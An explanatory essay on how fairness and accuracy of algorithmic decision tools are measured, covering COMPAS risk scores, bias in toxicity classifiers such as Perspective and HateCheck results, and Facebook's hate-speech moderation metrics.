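The proofs leave open whether the conflicting measures matter equally. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them wrong, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrong, so one in five Bs in each section should have been an A. But 10% of the papers that deserve an A in the first section get a B, compared with 40% in the second.

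A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the grade. But Long sees no reason for that student to wish they had been in the first section, because the teacher grades both the same way. He concludes that the gap is not unfair to the second section.

The example works because a student's section has no effect on the paper, but race can affect the record that a risk tool uses. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant may have more prior arrests than a White defendant who behaved identically, and would have good reason to prefer the other group's treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Grant's related argument that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would not reoffend struggle to show it. Long accepts that arrest data may be biased,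 but thinks the remedy is to correct the scores for that bias.

Long also asks what would happen if a high score brought a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would again require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. He would allow different thresholds where detention does more harm to one group, but he would justify them by that harm rather than by the base rate.

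Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a false positive rate depends on how risk is spread within a group, as well as on how the group is treated. Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 50% risk of reoffending, and every risk estimate is correct. One group has 50 people with a 60% risk and 50 with no risk. The court detains the first 50, including 20 of the 70 people in the group who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 29%. In another group, all 100 people have a 30% risk. The court detains none of them, so the false positive rate is zero. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, and the court applied the same standard to everyone.

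To show the effects of equalising error rates, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent rearrest from the Broward County data. They assumed that the right threshold for detention was 25%, which means detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to move the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. (The paper assigns these two thresholds to the opposite groups, but its argument works only with them as given here.) The court would then detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. They argue that both groups would be worse off, since most victims of violence know their attacker and much of the extra crime would fall on Black communities.

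A designer could also equalise the rates by making the tool worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced individual risk estimates for Black defendants with averages, the group's false positive rate fell to the rate for White defendants only once the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An agency that required equal false positive rates and checked nothing else could end up with such a tool.

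Calibration can mislead a buyer just as badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants in neighbourhoods with high default rates, much as banks did in the illegal practice of redlining.

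### The case for counting wrongful flags

Chouldechova worked out what unequal error rates do to people when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Among people who are not rearrested, the average penalty differs between groups by

(harsher penalty − lighter penalty) × (difference in false positive rates).

If every flagged defendant in Broward County had spent a year in jail and no one else had been jailed, Black defendants with no new arrest would have served about two and a half months more on average than White defendants with no new arrest. That difference would remain even if the scores were calibrated. Worse criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates, which persisted among people with few or no prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the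 odds of being wrongly flagged were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal precision is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, but that error rates are more relevant to fair treatment, because what the judge should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. She compares the number of false positives with the number of false negatives, because the balance between them reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. In Broward County, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, but only about three for every four among White defendants.

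That looks as if wrongly flagging a Black defendant counted as a less serious mistake. But different base rates can produce the same pattern even when a court weighs mistakes equally, so Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. Long agrees that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of bad data or underlying injustice, and that the harm from wrongful detentions may compound in a community that suffers many of them. But his example of the cash payment is a counterexample to the claim that fairness always requires equal rates.

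*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the conflict should not be treated as a limit on reform, because it arises from analysing a decision procedure in isolation. Chouldechova's penalty formula supports this argument. A court that cannot equalise the error rates can still narrow the difference between the penalties for flagged and unflagged defendants, for example by giving flagged defendants supervision instead of jail. Halving that difference halves the gap in average penalties between groups, even if the tool makes the same mistakes.

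### If the recorded outcome is wrong

Both proofs assume that the recorded outcome is correct. For COMPAS that outcome is rearrest, but many people who reoffend are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the recorded base rates, precision and error rates can be wrong by different amounts for each group.

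The conflict may then exist only in the records, not in the underlying behaviour. If two groups offend at the same rate but police arrest a larger share of offenders in one group, the recorded base rates differ, and a tool that predicts arrest imperfectly cannot meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. The theorem would not rule out a tool that met all three conditions for actual offending.

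Corbett-Davies and Goel think violent arrests are less prone to this kind of bias, and violent rearrest rates in Broward County were still 21% for Black defendants and 12% for White defendants. That makes policing less likely to explain the whole difference in base rates, but it does not establish how much of the difference is real. The general score was checked only against arrests, so a judge who reads it as the risk of a new crime may still be using a miscalibrated tool, even if its precision on arrests is equal across races.

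## Constructed test sentences: classifiers of toxic language

Whether a comment is toxic is a matter of opinion, so evaluators of toxicity classifiers have no equivalent of the arrest records used to evaluate COMPAS. Developers instead pay people to rate comments, then train the classifier on some of the ratings and test it on the rest. Researchers who want an independent check write unambiguous sentences of their own, such as "I am a gay man", and see how the classifier scores them.

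### How Perspective scores a comment

A publisher sends a comment to Perspective API and gets back a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the service, described the toxicity score as how similar the comment is to comments that people had called toxic. The software has no information about who wrote the comment, whom it addresses or what came before it. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They warn that a score of 0.9 does not mean that the comment is severely abusive or that 90% of raters would call it toxic.

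The early training data came from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and raters labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Jigsaw's published guidelines give raters four answers to choose from: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Jigsaw did not disclose who the raters were, so outsiders cannot tell whose opinions the scores reflect.

The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb built Perspective into their comment systems, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day. Around then, its engineers noticed sudden spikes in traffic. According to an interview with Perspective's lead engineer quoted by OODA Loop, companies including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sending it text from their language models to find out how toxic the text was. Of the 241 research papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 50 used Perspective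 to study online discussion, 61 used it to grade language models, 29 used it to filter their training data, and 83 tested Perspective itself.

There is little sign that a test score persuaded anyone to adopt Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its adoption partly to its being free, its ease of use and Google's reputation, and argue that institutional backing made it credible before anyone had validated it. Researchers then kept using it because earlier studies had. High scores may still have encouraged people to trust such classifiers. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles to Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media*, the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon says that models seem to do so well on tests that some people treat them as a "black box" for detecting toxicity.

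### "I am a gay man"

Jigsaw's own researchers published the best-known failure in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They trained a classifier on 127,820 Wikipedia comments and tested it on another 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic. Its AUC averaged 0.960 over ten training runs. Yet early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

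The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If toxic comments were as common in the training data as in the test data, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 10% of all training comments. A classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would therefore usually have been right.

The same figures show why the ordinary test set could not reveal the problem. At those rates, about 160 of its comments would have contained "gay", and fewer than 70 of these would have been harmless. Even if the classifier had wrongly flagged all of them, its false positive rate would have risen by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

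Dixon and colleagues wrote templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with dozens of identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appeared in the same templates, a difference in error rates between sentences with "gay" and sentences with "straight" could only come from those words.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented words. They matched the passages to comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a third model with 4,620 random passages from the same source.

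| Model | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, template sentences | Variation in false positive rates between terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| Balancing passages added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The last column adds up how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate. This total fell by 29% with the balancing passages and rose slightly with the random ones, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. The ordinary AUC hardly moved, so a team that watched only that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Even on the template sentences, the original model's overall AUC of 0.952 gave little sign of the problem.

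### Three AUCs that locate the error

Calculating a separate AUC for each identity does not solve the problem either. Suppose that a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every comment containing "gay". Those comments are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC for the group is unchanged. But a harmless comment containing "gay" may now score higher than a toxic comment about something else, and a website that uses one threshold for everyone can then flag the harmless comment and miss the toxic one.

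Jigsaw's researchers first tried to capture this with a single measure, the pinned AUC, but found it unreliable when identity groups had different shares of toxic comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed three AUCs for each identity. They call the comments that mention the identity the "subgroup" and all the others the "background".

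- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity. It is low if the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the identity with harmless ones that do. It is low if mentioning the identity leads to false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the identity with toxic ones that do. It is low if the classifier tends to miss attacks that mention the identity.

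Borkan and colleagues used the template sentences to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the balancing method.

| Word | Subgroup AUC, first model | BNSP AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
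| straight | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model almost perfectly separated toxic from harmless sentences containing "gay". But its BPSN AUC for the word was only 0.57, so it ranked a harmless sentence containing "gay" below a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time, little better than chance. For "homosexual" it did worse than chance. With "straight", the model had a milder fault in the other direction, scoring some toxic sentences containing the word below harmless sentences without it.

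A low subgroup AUC appeared only on real comments. Jigsaw had collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and asked raters to mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Among short comments about gay people, the first model's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely.

The real comments also showed more bias than the templates had, and showed that the repair was less complete than the template results suggested. The sixth model did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the balancing text, but results changed much less when longer comments were included. Scores did not improve for short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text.

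### Dialect and the raters

Adding harmless examples cannot correct biased labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for such bias in the labels given to African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, 95%.

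For their main experiments, Sap and colleagues trained their own classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They inferred dialect from each tweet's vocabulary. One classifier had the following results on its test data:

| Tweets | Accuracy | Harmless tweets wrongly labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

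The classifier was more accurate on African American English, but it wrongly flagged harmless tweets in that dialect five times as often. This is possible because raters had labelled most of the dialect's tweets offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly all of these tweets will match most of the labels. Breaking accuracy down by group, a common form of disaggregated evaluation, would have made the classifier appear to favour Black users.

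When Sap and colleagues ran this classifier on other tweets from people who had stated their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive as a White author's. The finding is evidence of bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which they assumed but could not test. They also found a significant correlation between dialect and Perspective's own scores, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

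An experiment on the raters gives a likely cause. Sap and colleagues had online workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

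So a label depends partly on what the rater knows about the author, and Perspective's raters had only the text. But the experiment cannot show which labels were right. Workers may have understood the tweets better once they knew the dialect, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and the paper does not compare their ratings with those of people who speak the dialect.

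### HateCheck

The Jigsaw templates tested for one kind of mistake. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for 29 kinds, using a method that software engineers use to check a program's functions one at a time. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as "No [identity] deserves to die". Five trained annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

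A December 2020 test used Perspective's "identity attack" score, the closest of its scores to hate speech, and treated anything above 0.5 as a flag. This flagged 89.5% of the hateful sentences but left only 48.2% of the harmless ones unflagged.

| Harmless sentences | Share that Perspective classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 84.1% |
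| Positive statements about a group | 54.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | 28.4% |
| Replies that criticise hate without quoting it | 18.4% |
| Replies that quote hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% |
| Hateful phrases reversed by a negation | 3.8% |

On sentences built from identity templates, Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups tested, including women and immigrants. Reporting results only by group would have hidden the failures, which appeared when the researchers sorted sentences by what the writer was doing with the words. Someone who quotes an insult to object to it repeats the insult's words, so software that relies on vocabulary will flag the objection too.

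A competing product, SiftNinja, had the opposite fault. It cleared 86.6% of the harmless sentences and caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

Constructed sentences let a tester change one word at a time, so if the classifier's score jumps, that word is responsible. The correct label is also clear, which is rare in this field, and an outsider can run the test without seeing the training data.

Constructed test sentences cannot give an error rate for real use, because the tester decides how many of each kind to include. Nearly all of HateCheck's harmless sentences are meant to be difficult to classify, whereas most harmless comments on a news site are easy. Perspective flagged 52% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured a false positive rate of 3.3% on a collection of real comments. The two studies used different Perspective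 scores, and the later one kept only comments on which all raters agreed, but most of the gap must come from the choice of sentences.

A website's operators could estimate its real errors from HateCheck only if they knew how often its users write each kind of sentence. A forum where people often discuss racism would have far more false alarms than one about gardening. Röttger and colleagues say that passing a test shows only that a classifier doesn't have that particular weakness, and they left out sarcasm, context and anything else where people disagree about the right label. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages but had to drop reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

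### When the raters disagree

HateCheck's designers could discard sentences that divided their annotators, but a website has to decide about every comment. Classifiers are usually scored against the label that most raters chose for each comment, which leaves the minority's opinion out of the test. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes that opinion in the test.

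They used Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments, each rated by between four and ten people. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, so they first estimated how often raters contradict themselves. In about 100,000 cases, the same person had rated the same comment more than once. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability

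2p(1 − p).

When 55% to 60% of raters had agreed on a comment, raters who judged it again changed their answer 29.1% of the time. This implies that about 18% of ratings were slips, meaning answers that didn't match the rater's settled opinion. If six of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the method estimates that 54% of the ratings are settled opinions that it is toxic, 28% are settled opinions that it isn't, and 18% are slips. Gordon and colleagues removed the slips and then scored classifiers against each remaining opinion separately.

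A hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority label had an AUC of 1 by the usual method and 0.73 by Gordon and colleagues' method. The best published model had scored 0.95 against majority labels, so the often-cited fall from 0.95 to 0.73 compares two different classifiers. Gordon and colleagues also trained a real model and scored it both ways. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 83% to 50%.

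The ceiling depends on how one estimates the slips, and another method gave 0.81. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. The correction moved the AUC in the right direction, but only about a third of the way to the value calculated from those raters' usual answers.

A better model of the same kind could not raise this ceiling, because any single decision about a disputed comment will displease someone. By contrast, when Gordon and colleagues applied their method to recognising everyday objects in pictures, the perfect classifier was still 91% accurate. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* also found disagreement in a survey of users. When Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. The paper suggests letting each person set their own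 threshold, which raised accuracy for individuals by 86%.

### Jigsaw's fixes and later tests

Jigsaw was more open about these failures than most companies. It disclosed the "gay man" problem, released the 1.8 million labelled comments and ran a public competition to build a less biased classifier. In a set of slides, it gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82 for toxicity, as an example of what a naively trained model gets wrong. It also said that its public demo, where anyone could type in a sentence, had helped it find and fix problems.

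The company also advised customers not to remove comments without human review, and it published model cards, short documents that state a model's test results and intended uses. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because of this openness, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

The fixes seem to have worked best on the sentences that prompted them. In 2024, *Lost in Moderation* examined a sample of false positives from each of five products. Neutral sentences that only named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But when the researchers tested sentences that differed only in their identity words, some of them built from Dixon's old templates, all five products still gave higher hate scores to words for LGBTQ people than to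 words for the majority.

Perspective also had faults in other languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a test in which Perspective scored a polite comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" at 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Nogara and colleagues (2023) found that German text scored consistently higher than text in any other language they tested, even in random Wikipedia summaries. According to research cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A publisher that applied its English threshold to other languages would remove too much in German and too little in Hindi.

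*Lost in Moderation* also measured error rates on four existing collections, each balanced between hateful and harmless text. The results for Perspective varied widely.

| Collection | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer comments by real users) | 0.97 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain (short posts, open hate) | 0.70 | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC (implied stereotypes) | 0.74 | 21.8% | 55.0% |
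| ToxiGen (mostly machine-written, implied hate) | 0.83 | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, whose data Jigsaw itself had labelled and released. On ToxiGen it missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences, which a buyer could not have learned from its AUC of 0.83. It usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful ones still fell below the threshold because they contained no insults. A lower threshold would have caught more of them.

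The other products had different weaknesses. OpenAI's filter missed 33% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. Google's separate moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

### A safety score for language models

Developers of language models needed a quick way to measure how often their models produced abuse, and Perspective was free. The standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of 100,000 sentence openings taken from real text, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. The model continues each opening, and Perspective scores the result. Developers treat a lower score as evidence of a safer model.

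Developers also used Perspective's scores to decide which documents to keep in training data, dropping any that it flagged. If Perspective flags a group's harmless writing too often, this filtering will remove more of that group's writing.

Two papers from 2021 measured the side effects of lowering language models' toxicity scores. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found that simple methods could greatly reduce a model's score, but also made the model worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained after these methods were applied. Albert Xu and colleagues found similar losses for African American English and for text that mentions minority groups.

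The toxicity score could not reveal this damage. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a model that has never learned the dialect will get a better score than one that uses it well. Hartmann and colleagues describe how the same classifier supplied training labels, filtered the text and graded the finished models. The final evaluation therefore counts the classifier's earlier errors as successes.

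The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective to keep up with new slang, but customers could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. In 2023 Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts openings. About 10,000 that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, changed their ranking. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could therefore have reported a safety improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

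### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers customers no help moving to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, reduced demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's other priorities. It does not mention bias or any test result.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement of Perspective or test it on a new sentence. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions to raters.

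The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind its "latest" label, as Jigsaw did. Newer filters such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models, and the user writes the definition of harmful content into their instructions. This makes the definition visible, but studies that use different instructions measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops working.

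## Company documents and user surveys: Facebook's moderation figures

Anyone could type a sentence into Perspective and see its score. Facebook gave outsiders no such access to its moderation software, so they had to judge it by the figures the company published. Most of the evidence against those figures comes from Facebook's own documents and surveys. A former employee leaked some of these in 2021, and state governments obtained others through lawsuits.

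### From 23.6% to 97%

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017 to about 95% by late 2020, according to *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, by Kantor, a Facebook product manager. By October 2021 it was above 97%. The company relied mainly on user reports in 2016 and later built software to find posts that nobody had reported.

Facebook executives cited moderation figures when the company was being criticized. In July 2020, while hundreds of companies were boycotting advertising on Facebook over hate speech, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote in an open letter that Facebook found nearly 90% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. In March 2021, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee that AI, not people, removed more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook took down.

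The metric does not support Zuckerberg's version, because it counts anything Facebook acted on before a user reported that particular item, even if a person made the decision. Meta explains that when a user reports a whole Page and a reviewer then finds a hateful post on it, removing the post counts as proactive unless a user had also reported the post itself. Kantor adds that human reviewers handle the more nuanced cases, including those the software finds.

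Clegg and Zuckerberg were defending software already in use. There is no sign that a lower rate would have led Facebook to withdraw it. When users were still finding most of the hate speech Facebook removed, the company responded by building more software.

### The leaked estimates

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. In one document, employees estimated that Facebook might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement.

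These figures were employees' estimates, not audited statistics, and any count of what a system misses is uncertain. But Facebook offered no competing estimate in its public reply. It objected to the conclusions people were drawing from the documents and denied misrepresenting its progress.

An internal estimate of 3–5% and a public figure of 97% can both be correct. Let M be the number of hateful posts removed after Facebook found them itself, U the number removed after a user's report, and H the number of hateful posts on the platform. Then

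proactive rate = M / (M + U), and recall = (M + U) / H.

Only recall depends on H. In an invented example, a platform has 100,000 hateful posts in each of two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Removed after the software found them | 944 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user's report | 3,056 | 120 |
| Total removed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Left up | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Proactive rate | 23.6% | 97% |
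| Recall | 4% | 4% |

The proactive rate rises as much as Facebook's did, yet the platform removes no more hate speech than before. The software now finds posts that users used to report. Facebook's removals did increase, as Kantor notes, but the proactive rate does not show that.

The rate can also rise because users report less. If the software in the example had still found 944 posts while removals after user reports fell from 3,056 to 1,000, the proactive rate would have doubled to 49% and recall would have halved to 1.9%. Meta accepts that better user reporting can lower the rate. Kantor mentions that people in areas with low digital literacy may not know they can report a post. The proactive rate could be high there simply because few people report posts.

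According to company documents reported by The Wall Street Journal, Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These deployment decisions would have improved the headline metric even if the software had found no more hate speech.

The Journal described the 3–5% estimate as a share of the views that hate speech received, which can differ a good deal from the share of hateful posts. Facebook sent posts to reviewers partly based on how fast they were spreading, so the posts it removed may have had larger audiences than most. But it may have removed some of them after most of their audience had seen them. The proactive rate doesn't account for the delay before removal or the number of views.

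### Facebook's case for prevalence

Facebook's preferred measure was prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech. The first published figure, for July to September 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11%. In 2021 it was 0.05%, or about 5 views in every 10,000.

To estimate prevalence, Facebook takes a sample of content views and sends the posts in it to reviewers who cover different languages and regions. The reviewers label each post according to Facebook's rules, and the estimate is the share of sampled views that went to rule-breaking posts. Facebook samples views rather than posts because one post may reach millions of people and another only a handful. The sample can include posts that the software missed and no user reported, so prevalence reflects failures that the proactive rate leaves out.

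Facebook also had a reasonable argument against being judged by removals alone, because its low removal rate was partly a choice. It said it had a "high threshold for automatically removing content", because a lower one would also remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. In tests, toxicity classifiers commonly made this kind of mistake. When the software was less certain, Facebook could show a post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

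The numbers give this argument some support. If removals prevented only 4% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have had, prevalence without them would have been about 0.052% instead of 0.05%. Removals on that scale could not have halved prevalence in three quarters. Something else must have, and a plausible explanation is that Facebook showed suspect posts to fewer people.

Prevalence is the share of all views that are of hate speech, so if people spend more time watching harmless videos, it falls even if they see as much hate speech as before. A low prevalence can also represent many views. If a billion people each saw 100 posts a day, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean 50 million views of hate speech daily.

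Measuring something so rare also takes a large sample and careful labelling. A sample of 100,000 views would contain about 50 of hate speech, but chance alone could easily make that 36 or 64, giving an estimate of 0.036% or 0.064%. Labelling errors matter even more. If reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless view in 2,000 as hate speech, they would double the estimate from 0.05% to 0.10%, while overlooking half of the real cases would halve it.

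### What users said they had seen

In a federal complaint filed in 2023, a coalition of states cited internal surveys by Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had seen hate speech or discrimination. The states contrasted these results with Meta's published prevalence of 10 to 11 views in 10,000 and alleged that the company's reports misled the public about how common harmful content was.

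The contrast is less damaging than it looks, because the surveys counted people and prevalence counts views. If views are independent and a share q of them are hate speech, a user's chance of seeing hate speech at least once in n views is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula as for false matches in a large gallery of faces.

| Posts seen | Chance of at least one, at 0.05% | Chance of at least one, at 0.105% |
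|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 99% |

At the 2020 prevalence, a Facebook user would have a 17.6% chance of seeing hate speech after viewing fewer than 200 posts, which an active user can do in a day or two. So the surveys do not show that Facebook miscalculated prevalence. If anything, the formula predicts that more people should have seen hate speech than said they had.

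One likely reason is that views of hate speech tend to cluster in the feeds of people who belong to certain groups or follow certain accounts. Suppose that hate speech has a prevalence of 0.05% on a platform but reaches only 5% of users, who view as many posts as everyone else. Hate speech would then make up 1% of what those users see. The published average would still be 0.05%, the same as if the hate speech were spread evenly across all users.

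Users' idea of hate also differs from Facebook's. The company's definition in 2020 covered direct attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. A survey respondent may also count a sneering joke that the rules allow, and the survey question included discrimination as well as hate speech. Kantor points out that people report many things that break no rule, such as posts from rival sports teams. A survey is therefore a poor way to count violations, but it is more useful for finding out how many people feel they have encountered hatred on the platform, which prevalence does not measure.

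The published figure of 10 to 11 views in 10,000 was for Facebook, so it should not have been compared with the Instagram survey.

Inside the company, Arturo Béjar tried to put user surveys alongside the official figures. He had led the engineering team responsible for protecting Facebook's users until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He worked on a survey that asked Instagram users about their experiences in the previous seven days. In it, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances, and 26% of those under 16 said they had seen hostility towards people because of their race, religion or identity. Béjar sent the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021 and described them to a Senate subcommittee two years later.

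Survey answers depend on memory and on who chooses to respond. But the recipient is the best judge of whether an advance was unwanted, and a reviewer who sees only the message may find nothing that breaks a rule. The weekly time frame also makes the result, "one in eight in a week", easier for a parent to understand and use than a share of billions of views.

### What the accountants left untested

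In reply to the leaks, Facebook pointed out that it had volunteered for an independent audit by Ernst & Young. In its 2022 examination, the firm supported Meta's calculations but gave no assurance about how Meta had identified or labelled violating content.

That exclusion matters most for prevalence, because the estimate depends heavily on the labels. If reviewers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample, EY could have checked every later step, found no error and approved a figure half the correct size. To test the labels, a second group of reviewers would have to judge the same posts without knowing the first group's answers.

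EY also had no reason to estimate recall, since Meta did not publish it. EY did not test how readers understood the figures. Meta explains on its website that the proactive rate omits undetected violations, but someone who heard only Zuckerberg's testimony would not have learned this.

### The New Mexico child safety case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children and other harms on its platforms. The state described its case in the briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) as being about Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content". On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, and set a penalty of $375 million.

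According to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the jury had to decide whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and another executive had misled users. It did not have to decide whether the proactive rate or prevalence was a valid measure, or whether Meta had calculated either correctly.

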